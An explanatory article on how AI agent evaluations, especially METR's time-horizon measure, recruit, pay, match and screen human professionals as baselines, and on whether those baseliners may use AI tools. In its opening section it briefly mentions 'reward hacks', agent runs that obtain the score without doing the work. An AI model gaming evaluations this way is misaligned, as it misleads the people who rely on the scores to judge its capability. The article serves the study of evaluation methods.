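# Using human professionals as baselines for AI agent evaluations: recruitment, pay, screening of attempts and use of AI tools

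## What a human baseline measures and why agent evaluations need one

A human baseline measures how people perform on the tasks that evaluators give to an AI system. Evaluators use it to judge how hard the tasks are and how good the system's results are. The most demanding baselines are those for AI agents. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, which is software that lets the model repeatedly run commands, edit files and read the outcome until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. To evaluate an agent, evaluators place it in a computing environment with written instructions, leave it to work alone, and score what it submits, usually with a program. They repeat each task because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what agents can do, starts six independent runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion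 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's reviewers then look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work.

### The trouble with raw success rates

The simplest result of an evaluation is a success rate, the share of runs that pass. It depends at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, reports that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 100% on quick single-step questions, 58% on a mixed set of software tasks and 4% on research-engineering problems that take people a working day. Its pooled rate could fall almost anywhere between 4% and 100%, depending on how many tasks of each kind were included.

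Benchmark makers often distort scores further by choosing problems that current models get wrong. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known question sets, did this, which all but guaranteed low first scores. Scores then rise until the benchmark saturates, meaning that models do about as well as errors in the benchmark allow, and researchers move to a harder one. The METR researcher David Rein said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that people who wanted to follow progress over many years were left comparing benchmarks by a rough sense of their difficulty. Lewis (2026) writes in *General capability* that one more point on a benchmark, unlike one more degree Celsius, does not always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis thinks every existing measure of AI capability has some version of this defect.

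A human baseline supplies a unit from outside the benchmark, though it does not remove the defect. A reader who has never seen the tasks can understand "The agent passes half the tasks that take a professional an hour." The baseline also puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard this anchoring to an external scale as the key idea behind METR's work. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number without human units and is therefore harder to interpret.

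A human baseline is hard to interpret without an account of how the people worked. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. It found that 49 give a human baseline, but only one of those states a time constraint for the people. A human score of 85% means something different if people glanced at each picture than if they studied it for ten minutes, and readers of the other 48 reports cannot tell how long people spent.

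Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned whether time is a sensible measure of difficulty. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about the same. Timing only people who can do each task would rate the two as equally hard, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein agreed that the measure works this way but defended it, because plenty of benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and models do very well on those but still do poorly on mundane work. Human time, with expertise factored out, was meant to get closer to the number of steps a task needs, though Rein called this speculative.

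The data support the choice reasonably well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average model success. On METR's later suite of 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with log human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose measured level rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved less than the tenfold gain suggests.

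### Baseliners, attempts and two ways to run them

A *baseliner* is a person paid to attempt evaluation tasks so that evaluators can compute a human baseline. An *attempt* is one baseliner's timed try at one task, and it ends when the person submits, gives up or runs out of time. The *target score* is the lowest score that counts as a success. *Task length* is the evaluators' figure for how long a skilled person needs to complete a task, either measured from successful attempts or estimated.

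"Skilled" here means having relevant expertise. Rein's example of a useless measurement was timing random people off the street, who would never do such work. The people METR wants still lack an insider's knowledge of the codebase, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

One of the two ways evaluators run attempts is to fix the score and record the time. In one task from the study by Kwa and colleagues, a baseliner gets a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data and has to make it run 30 times faster. The baseliner works until the program is fast enough, and the result is the number of hours that takes. The task is rated at eight hours in the study.

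They can also fix the time and record the score. Another task in the study gives the baseliner eight hours to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible, and the score is the script's final running time. To get a pass mark for agents, Kwa and colleagues averaged the scores of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on the task. They set the task length at eight hours for every task of this kind.

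A design that fixes the score yields no completion time for a person who never reaches that score. A design that fixes the time yields a usable score from every serious attempt, but the designers choose the task length, and the people influence only the pass mark. Stronger baseliners would shorten the task length under the first design and raise the pass mark under the second, so the agent would look worse under either one for the same work.

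The fixed-time design can also show how long people take to reach a given score, if evaluators log scores during the attempt. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the pilot compares the two models but provides no baseline for unaided people.

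### From human times to a time horizon

METR turns human times and agent results into one figure per agent, the *50% time horizon*: the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The model behind it is a logistic curve:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the probability that a given agent succeeds at a given task, and t is the task length, which for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful human times. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and the slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. METR first takes t from the human data, then finds the h and β that best fit each agent's record of passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 0.5, so the modeled chance of success is 50%.

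For an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 (using natural logarithms), the formula reduces to p = 1/(1 + t/60). The agent should pass a 15-minute task 80% of the time, a 60-minute task 50% of the time and a 240-minute task 20% of the time. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so this agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

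Now suppose the evaluators had hired people who were half as fast. The agent's runs stay the same, so only the human column changes.

| Task | Time with the first group | Time with the slower group | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 min | 30 min | 80% |
| B | 60 min | 120 min | 50% |
| C | 240 min | 480 min | 20% |
| Fitted horizon h | 60 min | 120 min | |

The agent now succeeds half the time on a task that counts as two hours long, so its horizon is two hours. For any set of tasks, doubling every human time t and the horizon h leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because log(2h) − log(2t) = log h − log t. After the doubling, the best fit therefore has the same β as before and an h twice as large. Any error that multiplies all the human times by some factor multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

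Trends are much less sensitive, because an error common to all tasks moves every agent's horizon together. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would distort the doubling time more. For example, if METR gave its strongest people the hardest tasks, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

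The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, though readers often mistake it for the time an agent can keep working. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

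### The human data behind the 2025 study

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, their word for attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of human work on three sets of tasks.

| Task set | Contents | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 open-ended machine-learning research problems | 8 hours, fixed |
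| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 single-step questions, such as which of four files probably holds a password | 1 to 30 seconds |

METR's own staff made the 249 attempts on SWAA, and 236 of them succeeded. The other 558 attempts, on HCAST and RE-Bench, took about four and a half hours each and account for nearly all of the hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update still rated difficulty by human time and added tasks that should take people far longer.

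HCAST matters most here because it covers the range from minutes to hours in which agents were improving. According to the appendix to the 2025 study, the HCAST baseliners were professionals with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same environment as the agents, on the open-source platform Vivaria, while METR recorded their screens and audio for manual review to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR then dropped failed attempts and those with problems such as the use of a forbidden AI tool.

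That left 286 successes from roughly 460 attempts. The main text gives the same 286 as the total for HCAST and RE-Bench together, but out of 558 attempts, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Depending on which total is used, the time spent on about 38% or 49% of attempts did not count toward any task's length.

The recorded times also include time not spent on the problem itself. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Across tasks, people spent over a quarter of the time reminding themselves of things they half knew, such as how to set up port forwarding.

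### The decisions, in order

Some of the choices behind a baseline are easy to disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences from the AI's test. The full sequence is longer:

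1. Choose between a target score and a fixed time, and decide what counts as success.
2. Decide what skill and how much context the baseliners should have, then find such people and match them to tasks.
3. Allow or forbid AI tools. RE-Bench allowed them, and Kwa and colleagues warn that its human scores may be too high as a result.
4. Set the pay, including any bonus for success or speed.
5. Fix the working conditions: instructions, software, time limit, and what to record.
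6. Review the attempts and discard the invalid ones.
7. Combine the remaining attempts into a task length or a pass mark, which includes deciding what to do with the failures.
8. Find a substitute for the tasks that nobody attempted or nobody finished.

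## Choosing and recruiting the people

Before recruiting anyone, evaluators have to decide whom the baseline should represent. On one job at METR, an insider needed five minutes and a skilled contractor needed over an hour and a half, and both times are correct. A company should compare an agent with the insider if it wants to know whether the agent could take over from its own engineers, and with the contractor if it would otherwise hire a freelancer.

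The broadest group to recruit from is the general public. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes comparing AI systems with the full range of human abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits tests that most adults can attempt. On a task such as speeding up code for a graphics processor, nearly everyone in the sample would fail, and evaluators would have almost no completion times.

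METR chooses professionals who have the relevant skills but no context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description leaves out. In their example, someone who maintains a piece of software has to fix a bug in it. The maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organization would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally good contractor has to work all of that out.

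### The pull-request experiment

Kwa and colleagues tested how much context matters, using five recent issues (requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's code repositories. METR staff had to resolve these issues anyway, and the models could not have seen them in training. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so they split it, making six items in total. They recorded the maintainers' times, had contract baseliners attempt the issues, and ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 between 5 and 12 times on each item.

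Maintainers graded the results by hand, as if reviewing a proposed code change (a pull request). A solution scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could accept it as is. Contractors also tried grading but agreed with one another much less, with correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% among maintainers.

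| Item | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

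On the four issues with times for both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The figure of 5 comes from issue 8 and is probably too low, because the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes.

The time-horizon formula gives a rough test of which human time predicts the agents better. On METR's ordinary tasks, Kwa and colleagues measured 50% horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1. With a slope of β = 1, these horizons imply the following averages over the four items:

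| Agent | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The contractors' times predict the scores of all three agents much better, which fits the paper's conclusion that horizons correspond better to the work of people with little context. However, there are only four items, and the actual scores include partial credit. Neither set of times explains which items the agents failed. Issue 11 and the second part of issue 9 each took maintainers five minutes, and contractors also took similar times on the two, yet o1 averaged 0.85 on one and 0 on the other. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten Python files.

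Contractors often struggled because they did not know the tools, and had to ask what DVC (software for managing data pipelines) was or what bootstrapping meant. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. A contractor who already knew DVC would have finished sooner, but the issue would have been no easier for the agents.

Lack of context seems to matter most on short tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of bug reports from public software projects, and its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues gave six of these tasks to their own contractors. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. One plausible reason is that learning a codebase takes a similar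 amount of time whatever the bug, so it can make a small fix take several times longer but adds little to a large one relative to its length.

The choice between insiders and outsiders can change how fast time horizons appear to grow, as well as how long they are. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days when calculated from the annotators' time estimates, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the annotators underestimated how long the short tasks take.

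METR designs its tasks to need little context, so the gap between insiders and contractors should be smaller than on the pull requests. METR still expects its figures to overstate the time an expert would need, because people doing equivalent work in their jobs know far more about it beforehand. But Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times too short for a typical professional. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, one of the study's main authors added that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster still.

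### Finding people

METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who did software tasks had more than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. HCAST, the task set that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute, had 140 baseliners, who made 563 attempts. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Nathan Witkin quotes these details from the HCAST paper in *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer.

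Recruiting through staff networks lets someone on staff vouch for a person's ability, and an acquaintance is perhaps easier to trust with tasks that METR keeps private so that they do not end up in training data. But people recruited this way tend to resemble the staff who know them.

An advertisement can reach people outside an organization's existing circle. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered remote, part-time work, on their own schedule, to people anywhere in the world who could complete at least 16 hours before the end of January. How far it reached beyond METR's circle depends on where people saw it. One copy ran on the website of New Zealand's effective altruism organization. The effective altruism movement has a strong interest in AI risk, so some of the site's readers may have been close to that circle already.

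Freelance and survey platforms supply more people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected answers from 424 people on Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The study recruited from a pool of people with experience of testing AI models and required fluent English, a desktop or laptop computer, and an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier Prolific work. It excluded people in Italy and Germany because some of the links in the tasks did not open there. Participants answered an average of 18 questions in about 53 minutes. An approval rate is reasonable evidence of care on three-minute questions, but it would not show who can write a fast program for a graphics processor.

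Another method is snowball sampling, in which participants recruit further participants. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that play a character stay consistent under questioning, recruited 63 people this way for its human comparison. The group included several nationalities but was skewed toward Koreans. Recruiting through staff contacts probably carries a similar risk, but the skew may be in training and work habits, and may be harder to see.

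Evaluators can also use their own staff, as METR did for questions that take 1 to 30 seconds to answer. Staff are readily available, and METR can choose people with the right expertise, but they may already know how a longer task works or what its author wanted. METR had people complete every task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Kwa and colleagues excluded those attempts from the baseline numbers because in-house staff had made many of them, or because the attempts had followed a different procedure.

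### Credentials and trial tasks

Credentials are easy to check, but they don't show that a person can do a particular task. According to Witkin, HCAST baseliners typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from a top-100 university. Either credential narrows the pool of candidates, but a graduate of such a university may never have debugged a network, and someone with five years in software may have worked on only one kind of website.

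METR proposed a more direct test in its advertisement. It welcomed applicants without formal credentials if they did well on a paid sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours. The trial measures the ability that the baseline depends on, through similar work, and lets in capable people whom a résumé filter would reject. But one trial is a small sample of someone's ability. A good result in cybersecurity is weak evidence of ability in machine learning, and a 15-minute trial does not show how someone copes with a problem still unsolved after six hours. The trial may also favor people who are quick at self-contained puzzles with automatic scoring, though METR's tasks are largely of that kind too.

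*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording participants' experience and self-rated competence, and objectively measuring their performance, before an experiment begins. The guidelines are for experiments that compare people working with and without AI, where expertise may change how much the AI helps. Baseline studies could use the same records to check whether people with higher trial scores were faster, and whether they received the harder tasks.

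OpenAI's stated requirements for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) were much stricter. The study covered 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, from law and nursing to film editing and real estate. Candidates needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those accepted had 14 years' experience on average, nearly three times the figure for METR's pool.

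Each GDPval expert turned a piece of their own professional work into a task. The task consisted of a written request, usually with reference files, and the finished product. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the expert's product with a model's version without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, matched or beat the human product in 47.6% of comparisons.

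The humans in GDPval's comparison are accomplished practitioners working from their own experience, so they are closer to METR's maintainers than to its contractors. A typical practitioner with only the written request would presumably have been easier to beat. GDPval's 47.6% and METR's 50% time horizon are therefore based on different kinds of people as well as different methods, and a reader cannot convert one into the other.

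### The people behind RE-Bench

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, required rarer skills than most HCAST tasks. Neev Parikh of METR said in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that some of the baseliners came from METR's professional network and others were students in leading PhD programs whom METR approached. The rest were applicants for machine-learning engineering jobs at METR, who attempted a task after passing the earlier rounds of hiring. Parikh could not say what share had PhDs, but noted that many very strong engineers at leading AI companies never went to graduate school.

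When METR recruits through its hiring process, earlier rounds have already tested the applicants, and METR uses the same exercise to judge them and to get a baseline. But applicants have different motives from contractors. Someone who wants the job has reason to keep improving a solution for the full eight hours, while a friend of a staff member may care less about the last few percent. A PhD student might know the research well but have less practice at writing fast code. Reporting scores separately for each recruitment route would show whether these differences mattered. A single average hides them and depends on how many people came by each route.

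Scores are on a common scale, where 0 means no improvement on the working solution everyone starts with and 1 means matching a reference solution that the task's author had typically spent several days on. Some baseliners scored above 1. Most people made little progress in the first two hours, which they spent reading and working to understand the problem, and then improved steadily. Agents usually had something running within minutes but later tended to repeat the same approach. The host, Nathan Labenz, put the leading agents of late 2024 between the 10th and 40th percentile of the human results over eight hours.

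An agent's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. If METR had recruited only engineers from leading AI companies, the same agents would probably have ranked lower, and they would have ranked higher against a group of recent graduates. The choice of people also affects time horizons, because the agents' pass mark is an average of human scores.

### Matching people to tasks

For RE-Bench, METR used each person's background to assign them the task they seemed most likely to do well on. Someone with fine-tuning experience, for example, got a fine-tuning problem. Most people did only one task, usually in a single eight-hour stretch.

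METR also matched people to HCAST tasks by hand. Rein explained on AXRP that a person can have the right general background but never have used a tool the task depends on. Evaluators then learn little about the task's difficulty if the person fails, and if the person succeeds after spending an hour reading the manual, that hour is included in the task length. Kwa and colleagues accept that their matching was probably imperfect, and the HCAST paper, as quoted by Witkin, reports that people sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise.

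Carefully matching people to tasks resembles how real work is assigned, since employers usually give a job to someone they expect to succeed at it. Matching becomes harder as tasks get longer. Rein said that METR has fewer baselines for its longer tasks because those tasks require more specialized people, who cost more and still fail more often.

Matching stronger engineers to longer tasks introduces a different error, which makes agents' progress look slower than it was. Suppose that strong engineers work twice as fast as ordinary ones, and that METR times an ordinary engineer on a one-hour task and a strong engineer on a task that would take an ordinary one eight hours. It records one hour and four hours. If an agent progresses from the first task to the second over 18 months, its recorded horizon doubles twice, or once every nine months. If ordinary engineers had done both tasks, its recorded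 horizon would have doubled three times, or once every six months.

Poor matching on long tasks has the opposite effect. If METR cannot find the right specialists and relies on generalists who struggle, long tasks look longer than they should and progress looks faster. Both errors could be present in the same data, and evaluators cannot tell from the times alone which is larger. They could find out by having some of their strongest people do easy tasks as well, so that they can compare the same people's times on easy and hard tasks.

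### How many people each task needs

Witkin estimates that each HCAST task in the 2025 study had about three successful attempts, probably more for easy tasks and fewer for hard ones. For the tasks that take only a few seconds, METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in question.

Whether three is enough depends on what the evaluators want to know. Suppose a single person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, about the spread that ErnestScribbler's reanalysis used. With n independent people, the typical error in their geometric mean falls to a factor of 2.3^(1/√n):

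| People per task | Typical error in that task's length |
|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.3 |
| 3 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | factor of 1.3 |
| 30 | factor of 1.16 |

Three people are too few to estimate the length of a single task precisely, and getting within 10% would take about 76 people. But a time horizon draws on many tasks, so independent errors partly cancel. If ten tasks lie close to an agent's horizon and three people attempt each, the typical error in the tasks' average length is about 16%. METR can therefore defend using few baselines per task. Kwa and colleagues simulated these errors by multiplying every task length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of human times, and the METR note describes the effect on the results as minimal.

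The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they are not. The 140 HCAST baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each, and a slow person made all of their tasks look long. More importantly, hiring more people from the same circle does not correct for differences between that circle and other engineers.

*PICon* recruited in five waves, compared the results after each wave with those from the wave before, and stopped at 63 people once the figures had settled. The paper acknowledges that the group was still not representative, and figures from a skewed source can settle on the wrong value.

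### The dispute over METR's pool

Witkin argues that about three people per task, all from one social network, are too few and too unrepresentative to show how long tasks take software engineers in general, let alone "humans". Witkin also points out that the error bars on METR's graph leave out uncertainty in the human times. METR computed the error bars by resampling tasks and agent runs after it had fixed the task lengths.

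Both points are fair. Witkin goes further and claims that proper confidence intervals are impossible here because the sample is biased and many attempts come from the same people. Researchers can handle repeated attempts, a familiar problem in statistics, by resampling people instead of single attempts. That would give valid error bars for engineers like METR's, but it would not make those engineers representative of anyone else.

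The pull-request experiment found insiders 5 to 18 times faster, but that ratio does not carry over to METR's benchmark. The pull requests came from a working codebase where context mattered a great deal, while METR chose benchmark tasks that need little of it. Witkin nonetheless cites the ratio as evidence and is certain that the human times are too long, which would make agents look far more capable than they are. Recruiting through METR's network may even bias the results the other way. If its contacts are unusually able, as Kwa and colleagues believe, their times are too short for a typical engineer, and agents look less capable than they should. These data do not show which effect is larger.

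METR did not comment on the article before publication. The METR note from January 2026, which answers critics in general, accepts that the horizons are imprecise and that different conventions for the human baseline, including the choice of baseliners, could change them by more than a factor of 1.25. Its author considers METR's choices reasonable and says that consistency mattered most because the main result is the rate of growth.

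Witkin answers that the errors are not consistent. Specialists might save little time on a two-minute task but a great deal on an eight-hour one, so a better sample of people would narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. The METR author replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so any such effect would be small. If the longest tasks are really half as long as METR thinks, the range loses one doubling and the trend slows by about 8%.

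The reply works well for the whole period since 2019 but less well for recent progress. There are only four doublings between 30-minute and 8-hour tasks, and losing one would lengthen the doubling time by a third. The METR note reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in their lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

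Kwa and colleagues checked whether their results depended on baseliners' ability. They repeated the analysis using only people whose skill they were very confident in. For tasks with at least two baselines, they also replaced the average time with the fastest and then the slowest. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes. These checks test for differences within METR's pool, but they cannot show how engineers from outside it would have done.

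## Deciding whether baseliners may use AI tools

Skilled engineers can finish some tasks far sooner with a current AI model than without one, so evaluators have to decide before the first attempt whether baseliners may use AI. They can ban it, permit it, or have some people work with it and others without it.

If baseliners can't use AI tools, the baseline shows how long a person needs to do the task without them. That suits a time horizon, which is stated in hours of human work. An hour of work without AI should also mean about the same thing from year to year, although people used to AI may now be slower without it.

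If baseliners may use AI, the baseline shows what professionals can do as they now work. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent would usually prefer this figure, because the engineer who would otherwise do the job also has AI. In an update on its studies of developer productivity, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code, just one such tool, accounted for about 4% of all commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. But allowing AI blurs the comparison between person and machine, because a baseliner could give the whole task to the model under evaluation and submit its output, leaving the evaluators to compare the agent with itself.

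Running both groups measures *uplift*, the difference AI makes to people's results. This takes many more people because evaluators are comparing two noisy figures. Suppose again that one person's time on a task is typically off by a factor of 2.3. With three people in each group, the ratio between the groups' times would typically be off by a factor of about 2. Reducing that error to a factor of 1.2 would take about 42 people per group. METR's productivity trials avoid part of the problem by having each developer do some tasks with AI and some without, so a developer's overall speed affects both sides of the comparison.

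Even a precise uplift figure covers only the tasks in the study. People with AI may take on work they would not otherwise have attempted, and a study that fixes its tasks in advance cannot measure this. METR's May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ greatly.

### METR's rules for HCAST and RE-Bench

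METR has both allowed and banned AI tools for the same pool of baseliners. It banned them on HCAST. In its advertisement for baseliners, METR also said they could use the internet but not large language models.

On RE-Bench, METR kept the same incentives but let people use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high. These tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so using AI raises the pass mark instead of shortening the task.

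A small rise in the human average can greatly lower an agent's success rate. Suppose unaided people average 0.5 on an eight-hour task, and six runs of an agent score 0.45, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70. Five of the six runs beat the human average and pass. If AI help raises that average to 0.6, only two pass, and the agent's success rate drops from 83% to 33%. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post that estimates horizons on a different set of machine-learning tasks, argues that AI help makes METR's horizons shorter because assisted people finish sooner. AI help does shorten horizons, but on RE-Bench it does so by raising the human score that agents have to beat.

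Kwa and colleagues do not estimate how much AI raised the RE-Bench scores. The tools of the time may not have helped much. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but they were working on projects they already knew. People starting on an unfamiliar research problem had more to learn, so a chatbot that could explain a library they hadn't used may have helped them more.

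METR's horizons still draw on both sets of tasks. METR says it generally gives people the same instructions, tools and access as the agents. This principle does not settle whether people may use AI, because even when a person and an agent can both search the web and run programs, the agent is also a language model itself.

### How AI help changes task lengths

On tasks where people work until they reach a target score, AI shortens the recorded time, and probably by more on some tasks than on others. Suppose that in 2024 AI could take over 80% of the work on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Suppose too that instructing the model and checking its work takes ten minutes whatever the task. The one-hour task then takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes. If the AI of 2026 can take over 95%, 80% and 50% of the same three tasks, the times are as follows:

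| Task | Unaided | With 2024 tools | With 2026 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 min | 22 min | 13 min |
| B | 240 min | 130 min | 58 min |
| C | 960 min | 778 min | 490 min |

An agent that passes task B half the time has a 50% horizon of four hours if the baseliners worked unaided, a little over two hours if they used 2024 tools, and just under an hour if they used 2026 tools. The same agent therefore looks weaker as people's tools improve.

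The apparent rate of progress also changes. Suppose a newer agent passes task C half the time. The horizon has grown fourfold between the two agents, from 240 minutes to 960, when measured by unaided times. It has grown sixfold when measured by times with 2024 tools, and more than eightfold with 2026 tools, because AI saves a larger share of the time on B than on C.

Pooling the two sets of assisted times is worse, because it gives up the consistency between baselines that METR considers most important. Evaluators tend to add longer tasks as agents improve, so they might have timed B in 2024 and C in 2026. The horizon would then appear to grow from 130 minutes to 490, a factor of 3.8. If they had instead timed B again in 2026 and kept the old time for C, it would appear to grow by a factor of 13, even though the agents' results are identical in every case.

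No single conversion factor would correct the pooled data, because in the example moving from 2024 to 2026 tools shortens A by a factor of 1.7, B by 2.2 and C by 1.6. Evaluators who already have assisted times could ask new baseliners to repeat some of the old tasks with current tools and measure how the ratio of old to new times varies with the length and kind of task. They would also need a record of which model each person used, which the label "AI permitted" doesn't specify.

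The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring tasks in "2022-unassisted-engineer hours", the time an engineer would have needed in 2022 without AI. For each new model, engineers would complete a set of tasks with the model's help, and researchers would compare their times with the unaided ones. The post estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much in a field such as cybersecurity. Two or three engineers per task would give a better estimate, and nobody should see the same task twice, because people are much faster the second time.

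That unit would solve the pooling problem, but someone would still have to do every new task without AI tools to establish how long it takes. The post acknowledges that people are increasingly unwilling to work this way.

### Writing a ban that people can follow

A ban on language models was fairly clear when using one meant opening a chatbot. Now Google often puts an AI-written answer above its search results, and popular code editors can suggest whole functions as the user types. A baseliner who searches for an error message may unintentionally read an AI's fix before reaching the first link. METR's one-line rule, which allowed the internet and banned language models, leaves unclear what that person should do.

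If evaluators cut off the internet, the baseline would partly measure how much engineers had memorized, because they normally look up documentation. Agents that kept their access would also have an advantage over the baseliners.

A total ban would also make some tasks impossible, because they involve using a language model. For example, one RE-Bench task is to get GPT-3.5 to solve as many competition programming problems as possible in Rust.

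*WeirdML Time Horizons* specifies the permitted tools more carefully. It rules out AI code generation, AI autocomplete, AI chat and agents. It allows documentation, research papers, tutorials, Stack Overflow and ordinary autocomplete, which lists existing variables and functions, shows how to call them, and suggests imports from installed packages. It does not cover AI-generated answers on search pages. No one had to follow these rules, because the post used language models to predict how long people would take.

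It does suggest a sensible dividing line, between tools that find or list what already exists and tools that write something new. A rule for real baseliners might read:

1. Do not use any tool in which a language model writes code, text or advice for you. This includes chatbots, coding agents, AI autocomplete and AI answers on search pages.
2. You may use documentation, forums, papers, software libraries and ordinary search results. You may also use editor features that list existing names, show how to call a function or check for errors.
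3. Work only in the browser and editor we supply. We have switched off their AI features.
4. If an AI answer appears anyway, close it and note the time and what you saw. We will still pay you for your time, and we will decide later whether the attempt counts.
5. If the task itself involves a language model, you may run that model as the instructions describe. You may not ask it how to do the task.
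6. If you are unsure about a tool, ask before you use it. We will stop the clock while you wait.

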